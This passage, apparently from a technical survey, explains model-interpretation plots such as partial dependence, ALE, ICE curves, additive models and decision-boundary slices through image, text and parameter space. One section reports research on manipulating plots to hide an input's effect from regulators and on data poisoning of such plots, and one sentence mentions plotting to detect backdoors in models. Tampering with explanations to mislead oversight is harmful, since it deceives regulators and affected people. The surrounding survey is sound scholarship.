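where $r_i$ now stands for all inputs except those two. A grid of 20 values for each input gives 400 coloured cells. People judge colour less accurately than almost anything else in Cleveland and McGill's ranking, so many heat maps also have contour lines with numbers on them.

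For the function $x_1 x_2$, the heat map is positive in two opposite corners and negative in the other two, which is why the average over $x_2$ is flat. In scikit-learn's map of bike rentals, humidity has about the same effect at all temperatures above 20 °C. Below that, rentals depend on both inputs together.

An additive function can also produce a colourful map, because the map includes the separate effects of both inputs. Apley and Zhu's two-input ALE plot isolates the interaction. It divides the plane into rectangular cells and, for each row in a cell, computes

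$$\big[f(z_k, w_m) - f(z_{k-1}, w_m)\big] - \big[f(z_k, w_{m-1}) - f(z_{k-1}, w_{m-1})\big]$$

where $z$ and $w$ are the edges of the cell along the two axes and the row's other inputs stay as they are. This is the change in the effect of the first input when the second one moves across the cell. It is zero for any additive function, and for $x_1 x_2$ it is the area of the cell. The method averages these values within each cell, adds them up across cells and then subtracts what belongs to each input alone.

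Apley and Zhu plotted the interaction between the hour of the day and the weather in their bike-rental model. The values ran from about −50 to +60 rentals, because bad weather reduces rentals most at rush hour. Around midnight the values rise as the weather gets worse, which a reader could mistake for people renting more bikes in bad weather. The plot leaves out the separate effects of hour and weather, and when Apley and Zhu added them back, worse weather reduced rentals at every hour.

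Two-input plots need more data and computation than one-input plots. With $x_2 = x_1$ and 20 bins for each input, only the 20 cells on the diagonal contain rows, and software must leave the other 380 blank or estimate them without data. Two-input PDPs of the bike data took about eight minutes each, compared with less than a second for ALE. A model with 11 inputs also has 55 pairs to plot, and some interactions involve three or more inputs.

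### Predictions for cases that never occur

In the example with $x_2 = x_1$, suppose the data has 1,000 rows and we use their values as the grid. The PDP then averages the model's output at a million combinations, only 1,000 of which occur in the data. The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever inputs are correlated. In Britton's example, a model of health records, a PDP for height includes predictions for six-foot-tall children. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that testing the effect of pregnancy this way involves as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

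A model still gives an output for these combinations, but nothing in its training data determined what that output should be. Hooker and Mentch tested such outputs on data simulated from known functions. In their simplest test, the output was $x_1$ plus a little noise. The other input, $x_2$, had no effect on the output but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. They trained 100 random forests on 200 points each. Near the data, the forests' output correctly depended on $x_1$ alone. In the two empty corners, where one input is high and the other is low, it also depended on $x_2$.

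This happens because a tree cuts the plane into boxes and predicts the average training output in each one. The corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low has no training data, so its box has to extend until it reaches some. In some trees it extends along $x_1$ to points where both inputs are low, and the prediction is far too low. In others it extends along $x_2$ to points where both are high, and the prediction is about right. The forest's average lies in between, which makes $x_2$ look as though it matters. Neural networks went wrong in a different way. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them, the outputs varied much more from one network to the next in the empty corners than near the data.

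In a larger test with ten inputs and 2,000 rows, Hooker and Mentch used permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when one column is shuffled. Shuffling creates the same impossible combinations as a PDP does. Forests and networks ranked the two correlated inputs above three others with exactly the same true effect, and often above one whose effect was 20 per cent larger. They ranked the inputs correctly when the inputs were independent. Linear models ranked them correctly in both cases, because they extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is linear. The problem therefore arises only when a flexible model is fitted to correlated inputs, which is very common. The networks' ICE lines also strayed far from the true relationship when the inputs were correlated.

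Apley and Zhu compared the methods in a similar test. They trained 50 neural networks on data where the output is $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise and the two inputs are nearly equal. The ALE curves were close to the true line and the true parabola every time, but many of the PDPs were too far off to be useful. They had no true function to compare with for the bike rentals. The PDP for how warm it feels outside kept rising past 40 °C, whereas the ALE curve peaked at about 26 °C and then fell. They prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense. That is a reasonable argument about how cyclists behave, but both plots correctly summarize the same network, which may well predict many rentals for combinations of weather that never occur.

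Whether this counts as an error depends on what we want to know. For $f = x_1 x_2$, the flat PDP correctly describes the function over the whole square, but it is a bad guide to the rows we have. In a trained model, the values far from the data are largely accidents of the training method. ALE depends on those values much less, though still slightly, because it moves each row to the edges of its bin. Wider bins move rows further, while narrower bins give noisier curves because they have fewer rows to average. Some statisticians still prefer PDPs. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, cite Grömping's argument that PDPs are conceptually sounder than ALE. They note that a PDP recovers the shape of one factor in a product up to a constant, even when the inputs are correlated. Apley and Zhu reply that it's unclear whether this is desirable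 when inputs are correlated.

### Plots that someone has manipulated

If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, the functions $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2$ give the same output on every row, but the PDP for $x_1$ is a flat line for the first and a parabola for the second. Someone who wanted to hide the effect of $x_1$ could therefore choose the first function without changing any prediction for a real case.

Xin and colleagues showed that this works on real data. They altered a model's outputs only for combinations that a second model classified as unrealistic, and chose the new values so that the PDP came out flat. Their first data set contains 100,000 car-insurance records, in which the driver's age has a correlation of 0.92 with another input. The second has 5,836 records of offenders in Florida, and the strongest correlation with age is only 0.58 in size. In both cases they flattened the PDPs of two inputs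 at once (age and race for the offenders) while preserving almost all of the model's original predictions. A simulated example suggests that strong correlations aren't necessary, since six inputs with correlations of 0.3 between every pair were enough. However, the flatter the PDP, the more predictions for real cases tend to change.

A PDP averages over a data set, so it can also change when the model stays the same. In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) searched for small changes to the data that would bend the curve without altering the column on the horizontal axis. By altering two other columns, they made a heart disease model's predicted risk appear to either rise or fall with age. They measured the change in the data with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Its mean over the columns was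 0.027 for one direction of the curve and 0.021 for the other. This measure compares one column at a time, so it can miss changes in how the columns combine, which strongly affect a PDP.

More complex models were generally easier to manipulate in this way. For boosted trees on the heart data, the largest change Baniecki and colleagues could produce grew from 1 to 321 on their scale as the number of trees increased from 10 to 320. For random forests, however, it fell from 62 to 13. The attack assumes that whoever checks the model can't see the original data. Baniecki and colleagues say they hope nobody is doing this in practice.

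These results matter because regulators rely on such plots. According to Xin and colleagues, under guidance for US state insurance regulators, companies that set prices with tree-based models are expected to submit plots of how each input relates to the prediction. An honest company's PDP may still be informative, but a flat PDP from a company with a reason to hide something is weak evidence that the input has no effect. ALE should be harder to fool by changing the model because it uses inputs close to real rows, but Baniecki and colleagues left attacks on ALE to future work.

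### Plotting one region at a time

Another response to both problems is to split the rows into groups and give each group its own curve. Britton's program, VINE, groups rows whose ICE lines have similar shapes, looks for a short condition that describes each group, and draws the group's average next to the overall PDP. In the example with $x_2 = \pm 1$, the ideal result is two lines, a rising one labeled "$x_2 = 1$" and a falling one labeled "$x_2 = -1$". Britton tested such plots by measuring how well a model's predictions can be reconstructed from the information in them. VINE's plots did better than PDPs on several data sets, but the test didn't involve any human readers.

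Splitting also reduces the number of unrealistic combinations, as long as each curve covers only the range where its group has data. In the earlier example with $x_2 = x_1$, suppose we split the rows at zero. The average of $x_2$ is 0.5 in the upper half and −0.5 in the lower half, so the PDPs for those halves have slopes of 0.5 and −0.5. The two pieces form a V when joined at zero. Splitting each half again gives slopes of −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, the same as in the four-bin ALE calculation. As the groups get narrower, the joined pieces approach $v^2/2$, which is the ALE curve apart from a vertical shift.

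Hooker and Mentch similarly suggest drawing each line of an ICE plot solid only where $x_1$ takes realistic values for that row. They could calculate these ranges because they had simulated the data, but real data would require estimating them. They also warn against averaging only the solid parts. In our example, each line is realistic only at its dot, so this average would be $v^2$, which again credits $x_1$ with the effect of $x_2$.

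In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) measure the variation that averaging hides instead of drawing more curves. An existing score ranks inputs by the standard deviation of their PDPs. They instead calculate the standard deviation of each ICE line and average the results. For $x_1 x_2$ with $x_2 = \pm 1$, the PDP score is 0, but both ICE lines have a standard deviation of about 0.58, so the new score is about 0.58. They prove that the PDP score can't exceed the new score for functions that are sums or products of one-input functions.

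They also use the spread of the scores across lines as a measure of interaction. In this example it would be zero, because the rising and falling lines vary by the same amount, even though the interaction is very strong. A third measure, based on correlation, describes how interactions change the relationship between input and output. The whole approach assumes that the inputs are independent, which is reasonable for an engineer who chooses which designs to simulate but often false for data about people.

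*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricted versions of ALE plots and importance scores that stay closer to the data when inputs are correlated. It reports theoretical and numerical results in which these versions reduce or eliminate extrapolation. However, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned substitutes for slow simulations, still lists highly correlated inputs among the conditions that are difficult for explanation methods. One way to avoid averaging over other inputs is to train an additive model, whose one-input curves can be drawn exactly.

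## Can a model be built so that its plots are the whole model?

An additive model with $p$ inputs has the form

$$g(\text{prediction}) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Each $f_j$ is a shape function, which takes one input and returns a number, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The link function $g$ converts the prediction to a scale on which the contributions add up. If the model predicts a rent, $g$ can leave the number unchanged. If it predicts a probability $q$, $g$ is usually the log odds, $\ln(q/(1-q))$, because a sum can take any value while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

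A line plot shows all of a shape function, since the function has only one input. The $p$ plots and the constant therefore determine every prediction, including predictions for cases unlike any in the data. Unlike a slice or a PDP, these plots don't depend on the values of the other inputs. Software usually divides each numeric input into bins and learns one height for each bin, as *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains. The plot is then a staircase, and the heights of its steps are parameters of the model. A model with 10 inputs and 20 bins for each has 201 parameters, including the constant.

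To see how a prediction works, suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. The constant is −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 10 per cent. We look up the applicant's value on each of three plots and read off the height:

| Input | Applicant's value | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | 30,000 | +0.4 |
| Debt as a share of income | 45% | +0.9 |
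| Years in current job | 6 | −0.3 |

The total is $-2.2 + 0.4 + 0.9 - 0.3 = -1.2$, and the probability is $1/(1 + e^{1.2})$, or about 23 per cent. If the debt share were 20 per cent, where the curve's height is −0.2, the total would be −2.3 and the probability about 9 per cent.

Reducing the debt share in this way lowers the total by 1.1 for every applicant, whatever their income or job, but the change in probability depends on the applicant's starting total. An applicant whose total was 0 would go from 50 to 25 per cent, a drop of 25 points instead of 14. So ICE lines for this model are parallel if we plot log odds, but not if we plot probabilities.

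### Heat maps, small networks and networks of curves

In an explainable boosting machine, each shape function is a sum of many small decision trees that all use the same input. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes how training goes through the inputs in turn, with each new tree correcting part of the remaining error. The trees for one input add up to a single step function, so the model still has one curve per input.

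These models often also include some functions of two inputs, which software draws as heat maps. Training first fits the one-input curves, then ranks all pairs of inputs by the interactions left in the errors and adds the strongest pairs. The plots together still show the whole model. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) calls such graphs "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction, but adds that the two-input functions are harder to visualise.

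A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up the networks' outputs. Each network may have thousands of parameters, but it computes a function of one input, so a single curve shows everything it does. Together, the curves show the whole model because it can't represent interactions between inputs.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which date from 2024, have a learned one-input function on every connection, and their units only add. With one layer, such a network is an additive model. With more layers, we can still plot every function, but the plots become much less useful. For example, two layers can compute a product:

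$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

The first layer has four straight lines, which produce $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and the second has two parabolas. The six curves describe the network completely, but none shows how the output responds to $x_1$, because the parabolas have $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ on their horizontal axes.

Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that one-input functions and addition are enough to build every continuous function of several inputs. So being able to draw every part of a model doesn't guarantee that we can understand it. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, points out that the one-input functions in the theorem can't in general be smooth, and that the standard constructions use fractal-like curves. He sees a milder version of this in additive models, whose curves may become very jagged when they make up for missing interactions.

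### The asthma graph

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method learned written rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

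Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. The abstract of a later talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, emphasises that their risk was low only because of that treatment. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients' risk low.

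The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. So they chose logistic regression, an additive model whose shape functions are all straight lines.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a boosted additive model on 14,199 patients from the project. The model had 56 graphs, one for each of its 46 inputs and ten pairs of inputs, and the graph for asthma again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. This time they could repair the model by setting that graph to zero, or by redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. Neither repair requires retraining or changes any other graph. Each graph's heights average zero over the training data, so removing a graph doesn't change the average risk score there.

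The rule learner had already found the asthma pattern, so finding it again in a graph is modest evidence for plotting. Two other graphs are better evidence because they showed patterns the original project hadn't noticed. Risk was lower for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate revealed a different problem. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, where no patient had a recorded value, apparently because the data set stored all normal heart rates as 0.

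The graphs helped the team find suspicious patterns, but an expert has to choose the correct height for asthma because the data contains little information about how these patients fare without intensive care. Deleting the graph leaves in place any part of the effect that training assigned to related inputs, such as wheezing. Whether the model needs repair at all depends on its use. In his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the original a good model for health insurers, who want to predict what happens under current treatment.

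### Multiplying instead of adding

An additive model without pair terms can't represent the earlier rent function, $10A + As$, because area and storey interact. But the function equals $A(10 + s)$, a product of two one-input functions. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026) proves that one-input curves are enough to rebuild such products, up to constants.

Suppose the data has two flats, one of 40 square metres on the ground floor and one of 60 square metres on the fifth. The PDP for area is $12.5A$ and the PDP for storey is $50(10 + s)$. Each is one factor of the rent multiplied by the average of the other. The product of the two curves is $625A(10 + s)$, so dividing it by 625 gives the exact rent of any flat, even though the slope of 12.5 was not correct for either flat in the data.

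This fails if the average of a factor is zero, as it was for $x_1 x_2$. Liu and Hiabu avoid the problem by requiring all factors to be positive. Their model is a sum of stages, each of which subtracts one product of positive functions from another. For inputs between −1 and 1, two stages can represent $x_1 x_2$:

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(2+x_1)(2+x_2) - (2+x_1)(2-x_2)\big] + \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(2-x_1)(2-x_2) - (2-x_1)(2+x_2)\big]$$

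Every factor now has a visible slope, but the PDP of the whole model is still flat because the slopes cancel when we add the four products. A complete drawing therefore needs separate curves for each product, eight in this case, and the reader has to multiply the heights within each product before adding the results. With ten stages and eight inputs, there can be 160 curves.

Liu and Hiabu compared their method with other interpretable models on 27 data sets. Their method and the explainable boosting machine were each the most accurate on five, and an older method that also multiplies one-input functions was the most accurate on 13. Liu and Hiabu tested each model on a single random split of the data, so a different split could easily change the order of models with close results.

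### Training a network until its slices agree

Di Cecco starts with an ordinary network, in which all inputs can interact, and adds a penalty for interactions during training. To measure them, he takes two rows of data, $a$ and $b$, and exchanges their values of one input $i$, which gives two new rows, $a'$ and $b'$. The measure is

$$Q_i = f(a) - f(a') - f(b') + f(b)$$

The two flats above rent for 400 and 900. If we swap their areas, both rents become 600, so $Q = 400 - 600 - 600 + 900 = 100$. For an additive function, $Q$ is zero because every height is added once and subtracted once. Di Cecco also proves the converse, that if $Q$ is zero for every input and every pair of points, the function is additive. His proof assumes that all combinations of input values are allowed.

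Apley and Zhu's two-input ALE plot uses the same kind of difference, but $Q$ tests one input against all the others at once. $Q$ also works for ReLU networks, unlike the usual calculus test, which measures how the slope along one input changes as another input moves. The slope is constant on each linear piece of a ReLU network, so that test gives zero even when the inputs interact. $Q$ compares points on different pieces, so it detects the change in slope between them.

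Training minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the average of $Q^2$. Di Cecco tried a range of values of $\lambda$ on a data set of house prices in 20,433 Californian districts, with eight inputs. Without the penalty, the test error was 0.370 and the average $Q^2$ was 0.855. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the average $Q^2$ fell by 91 per cent and the error rose only to 0.378. With $\lambda = 10$, the average $Q^2$ was about 0.001 and the error was 0.423. So most of the network's interactions contributed little to its accuracy, but removing nearly all of the rest raised the error much more.

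He also plotted slices along each input, holding the other inputs at their averages. The slices for income and the age of the houses looked nearly the same at every penalty strength. Those for latitude and longitude were irregular without the penalty, changed as $\lambda$ increased and settled at around $\lambda = 10$. A slice stops depending on where we take it as $Q$ approaches zero. Di Cecco didn't check this directly, because he took all his slices through the same average point. He suggests taking slices through several points to see whether they coincide, which would be an easy test for any model. The penalty covers only combinations made by exchanging values between real rows, so it guarantees nothing about other combinations.

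He measured each input's interactions early in training and at the end, in 20 runs on four data sets. The rank correlation between the two averaged only 0.25. The strength of an interaction in an unrestricted network is therefore a poor guide to whether a network keeps it under the penalty, and perhaps also to which heat maps are worth adding to a boosted model.

If a model is already trained, we can instead fit an additive approximation to it and measure the approximation's error. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) divides the mean squared difference between the model and its approximation by the variance of the model's output. For $x_1 x_2$ with $x_2$ equal to 1 or −1 at random, one-input curves capture nothing, so the ratio is 1. If $x_2 = x_1$, the product equals $x_1^2$ on every row, so the ratio is 0.

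*Interpretable Architecture Neural Networks for Function Visualization* (Zhang and Apley, 2023) describes a method whose plots include interactions between inputs. The method approximates a function by a surface over one input and one number computed from all the others. It then plots that number as a surface over another input and a number computed from the rest, and so on. For a four-input formula for wave height, a first surface with amplitude as the single input accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation. Starting with any of the other three inputs worked less well. As in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, one axis shows a computed quantity whose meaning the reader has to work out from further plots.

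### Different curves for the same data

When inputs are correlated, effects can move from one curve to another. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, then $x_1 + x_2$ and $5x_1 - 3x_2$ give the same prediction for every row. The first function plots as two gently rising lines, and the second as one steeply rising line and one falling line. Both sets of plots describe their functions correctly. The functions differ at points such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, but the data contain no such points, so we can't determine from the data which function is right.

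Statisticians can choose among such curves by defining them so that only one answer is possible, as ALE does. They can also penalise correlation between the fitted curves during training, which Di Cecco recommends combining with his own penalty. Both methods make the curves more repeatable, but the choice is a convention and adds no evidence about which input has the effect.

Models' plots also differ on real data. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of additive model on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. The four most relevant models all scored between 74.2 and 74.5 on a standard measure where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. One had a nearly flat curve for race, while two others showed a clear racial difference. One showed no effect of the length of stay in jail, and another showed risk rising steeply with it.

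The flat curve for race came from a boosted model that always adds its next tree to the most informative input. Such a model uses few inputs, and Chang and colleagues argue that it can hide the effect of race inside correlated inputs. It can also be less accurate for small groups. Compared with the version that adds trees to each input in turn, its error on census data was 5 per cent higher overall and 19 per cent higher for the 271 people in the smallest racial category.

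Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models that use many inputs. In intensive care data, many patients had no blood oxygen measurement, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. These patients were mostly healthier than the others, so the true curve drops sharply at 332. Boosted trees showed this drop, but a smooth spline model did not. However, trees can also show jumps that aren't real. On simulated data where the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, they produced a jump at 225.

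Di Cecco's results are more reassuring. He compared curves from four kinds of additive model on the Californian data and found that they agreed wherever there were many districts and differed only at extreme values. This is one data set, and he notes that a shared preference for smooth curves may explain part of the agreement. Still, training several additive models and drawing their curves together is an easy check. Where the curves disagree, their shapes depend more on the training method than on the data.

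### The cost in accuracy

Additive models can be as accurate as unrestricted ones, depending on the data. Di Cecco's mean squared errors on six data sets show how much the cost varies. The units differ between rows, so only numbers in the same row are comparable:

| Data set (rows) | Unrestricted network | Penalised network, $\lambda = 1$ | Neural additive model | Additive boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
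| California housing (20,433) | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.338 |
| Abalone (4,177) | 4.74 | 4.40 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Red wine (1,599) | 0.534 | 0.448 | 0.500 | 0.412 |
| Concrete (1,030) | 64.2 | 70.4 | 80.1 | 32.3 |
| Bike rentals (728) | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.478 | 0.425 |
| Boston housing (506) | 9.90 | 10.65 | 15.91 | 13.27 |

On small data sets, forbidding interactions can help by preventing the model from fitting noise. On the Californian data, the effect of location depends on latitude and longitude together, and every additive model does worse than the unrestricted one. The unrestricted model here is a small neural network, which is not the strongest competitor for tabular data. In Liu and Hiabu's comparison on Californian housing, XGBoost, a standard package for boosted trees, had a typical error of about 45,000 dollars, compared with 48,900 for an explainable boosting machine with pairs.

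In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, the same as XGBoost. TabICL scored 0.8440. It is a tabular foundation model, a large network that learns from many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new one without further training. The boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for the 88,413 people in the test set, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

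This result may not hold for other problems, and a model can now match boosted trees and still fall short of the best available models. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores over 49 classification data sets of 0.854 for the foundation model TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models usually gain 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. Someone who chooses an additive model for its plots may lose about that much on a typical table, though neither figure comes from a direct comparison with additive models.

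### Pixels and words

All of this assumes each input means something to the reader. An additive model of a 100 by 100 greyscale photograph has 10,000 curves, each showing how the brightness of one pixel changes the output. An edge is a relation between neighbouring pixels, so the model can't respond to it, and moving an object slightly to the left changes which curves apply to it. An additive model of word counts gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score.

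One reply is to turn the raw data into meaningful columns first. Caruana and colleagues did this in a second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its 3,956 inputs included summaries of doctors' notes. The graphs show everything the model does with the columns, but not how the text was turned into columns. If a neural network produces the columns, most of the learned function may be in that network, which the graphs don't show. The readmission model also had 4,456 terms, far too many to look through, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that raised each patient's risk most.

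## What does a flat slice through a very large space show?

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Changing one of them hardly affects an image classifier's output, so we need to change many at once to get a useful slice. We can choose a line or plane that runs diagonally through all 3,072 dimensions and plot the classifier's output along it. The same method works for a model's parameters. The plot covers only a tiny part of the space, and how much we can infer about the rest depends on which directions we choose.

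### Planes through three images

The simplest slice follows the line between two images, $(1-t)x_1 + t x_2$, as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Halfway along, every pixel is the average of the two originals, and the picture looks like a double exposure. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) plotted a classifier's output along such lines. Most lines crossed the decision boundary (the border between inputs assigned to different classes) only once. Some crossed it several times, which was more common for lines between test images than for lines between training images.

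In 2022, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, extended this to planes through three images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The first axis is $v_1 = x_2 - x_1$. For the second, they take $v_2 = x_3 - x_1$ and remove the part that runs along the first:

$$w = v_2 - \frac{v_2 \cdot v_1}{v_1 \cdot v_1}\, v_1$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With three-pixel images $x_1 = (0,0,0)$, $x_2 = (1,1,0)$ and $x_3 = (1,0,1)$, we get $w = (1,0,1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1,1,0) = (0.5, -0.5, 1)$. Every point on the plane is $x_1 + a v_1 + b w$, and the third image is at $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$. Software runs the classifier on a grid of these points and colours each one by its predicted class. Points inside the triangle formed by the three images are blends of them, but points outside it can have impossible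 pixel values. At $a = 0$, $b = 1$, for example, the second pixel is −0.5, which is darker than black.

Planes through random points are much less informative. When Somepalli and colleagues shuffled the pixels of their images before plotting, the plots showed large uniform areas with few features. They proved that a network whose output varies smoothly gives almost the same output for nearly all images made of random pixels. For example, an image's average brightness can be anything from 0 to 1, but the average of 3,072 random values has a standard deviation of only about 0.005. So a random plane would not show what the network does with photographs.

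Somepalli and colleagues trained seven kinds of network three times each, from different random starting parameters. Repeated runs of the same kind usually gave similar pictures. In a plane through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, two of the designs consistently labelled a region "automobile", but the convolutional networks (which apply the same small set of weights all over an image) did not.

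Similar pictures could be a coincidence of the chosen plane, so they also measured how often two training runs gave the same class across 500 planes, with 2,500 points in each. The runs agreed at 83.7 per cent of the points for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, 75.1 per cent for a vision transformer and 66.5 per cent for a design called MLP-Mixer. But the Mixer was more accurate on test images than the vision transformer (82.0 per cent against 75.5). Agreement between runs therefore suggests that a shape comes from the design and the data rather than chance, but it doesn't show that the shape is correct.

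Somepalli and colleagues also plotted these planes for ResNet-18 networks of several widths, trained with incorrect labels on 20 per cent of the images. Test error peaked at the width where the network had just enough parameters to fit most of the labels, including the wrong ones. At that width the regions broke up into many small fragments. In a network twice as wide, the boundaries were smooth again. *Model X-ray* (2024) plots a larger part of the same kind of plane to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model.

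### Maps of a whole data set

A plane usually contains only the three real images that define it, whereas a decision boundary map is meant to fit a whole data set into one picture. First, a projection such as t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, gives each image a position on the map. A second network then learns to turn positions back into images. Software uses it to generate a synthetic image for every pixel of the map, runs the classifier on that image and colours the pixel by the resulting class.

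These maps can be badly wrong, and Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) measure by how much in *ShapDBM*. Map accuracy is the share of real images that land on a pixel whose colour matches the class the classifier gives to the image itself. For a single class, map precision is the share of images in its coloured zone that belong there, and map recall is the share of its images that fall in that zone.

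Watkin and colleagues' classifier was 95.3 per cent accurate on SVHN, a set of almost 100,000 photographs of house numbers, but the ordinary map of it was only 25.3 per cent accurate. The map showed many small islands, and someone who trusted it would wrongly blame the classifier for them. Watkin and colleagues got a much better map by projecting Shapley values instead of pixels. A pixel's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when it is added to different subsets of the other pixels. Two photographs that look different can have similar Shapley values if the classifier relies on the same parts of them, so they land close together on the map.

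| Data set | Classifier accuracy (%) | Map accuracy from pixels (%) | Map accuracy from Shapley values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 99.6 | about 96 | 91.8 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 95.3 | 25.3 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-4, photographs in four classes | 89.9 | 49.4 | 44.4 |

The method made the other two maps slightly worse, and both maps of CIFAR-4 give the wrong colour for more than half the images. The method is also slow. It took about 21 hours for SVHN, although a map made from 10,000 of the photographs took three hours and was just as accurate.

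In the SVHN map, the digits 3 and 7 each had several separate zones, because the network treated bright digits on a dark background differently from dark digits on a bright one. Watkin and colleagues applied an edge filter to images of those two digits only, and accuracy rose by 1.3 per cent. An earlier team that filtered every image had gained 0.65 per cent. The larger gain may not carry over to new photographs, because filtering only the 3s and 7s requires already knowing which digit each image shows.

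Another weakness is that the synthetic images for CIFAR-4 don't resemble the originals. Watkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the aim is to explore the classifier, not the data. But Hooker and Mentch's tests on tabular data showed that a model's outputs far from its training data are largely accidents of training, and the same is probably true here. Even a perfectly accurate map covers only one curved surface through the space of images.

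### Slices through text

Text can't be blended like photographs, because no token lies halfway between two others, but a prompt can contain numbers, which can be varied. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used this method to plot in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. They generated points of two classes in a plane, wrote up to 256 of them into the prompt as pairs of numbers with labels, and asked the model for the label of a new pair. Repeating the question for a 50 by 50 grid of new pairs takes 2,500 queries and gives a picture with two colours, one for each label.

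They tested open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In the easiest task, where a straight line separates the two classes, every language model they compared had a ragged boundary with 128 examples, with patches of one colour inside the other. Standard classifiers find a smooth boundary with fewer examples. Larger models weren't noticeably smoother, and more examples raised accuracy without removing the patches. Reordering the same 32 examples or renaming the labels also changed the picture. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

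The usual test of accuracy can miss such patches. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on 100 new points. If wrong patches cover 1 per cent of the square, about 25 of the 2,500 grid points fall in them, but there is a 37 per cent chance that none of 100 random test points does.

Two colours can also make the boundary look more erratic than it is, because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 get different colours. When Zhao and colleagues stored the parameters of Llama-2-7B with 4 bits each instead of 8, the labels flipped mostly where the probability was close to 0.5. A plot of the probability would show only a small change there.

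Further training of Llama-3-8B on the 128 examples left the boundary ragged, but training on 1,000 similar tasks made it smoother. This worked as long as the training changed the attention layers or the lists of numbers that represent tokens, not just the final layer.

Those lists, often called word vectors, give us another way to draw the plot. Instead of a typed word, we can give the model the list $(1-t)\,e_{\text{cat}} + t\,e_{\text{dog}}$, where each $e$ is a token's vector, and plot the output as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The curve is continuous, but only its two ends correspond to real text. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few tokens have nearly identical vectors, such as "hi" with and without a space before it, and that exchanging them barely affects the output. Most other exchanges affect it more.

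Word vectors are parameters. If "cat" occurs in the prompt, moving its vector towards the vector for "dog" has the same effect as editing the stored vector and leaving the prompt unchanged. So this plot is also a slice through parameter space.

### Moving the parameters

Let $\theta$ be the list of all parameters of a trained model, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two other lists with the same number of entries. A slice through the loss surface, which is the training error as a function of the parameters, plots

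$$L(a, b) = \text{loss}(\theta + a\,d_1 + b\,d_2)$$

The trained model is at $a = b = 0$. Every other point is a different model, and software has to run that model on the data to find its loss. People often fill $d_1$ and $d_2$ with random numbers.

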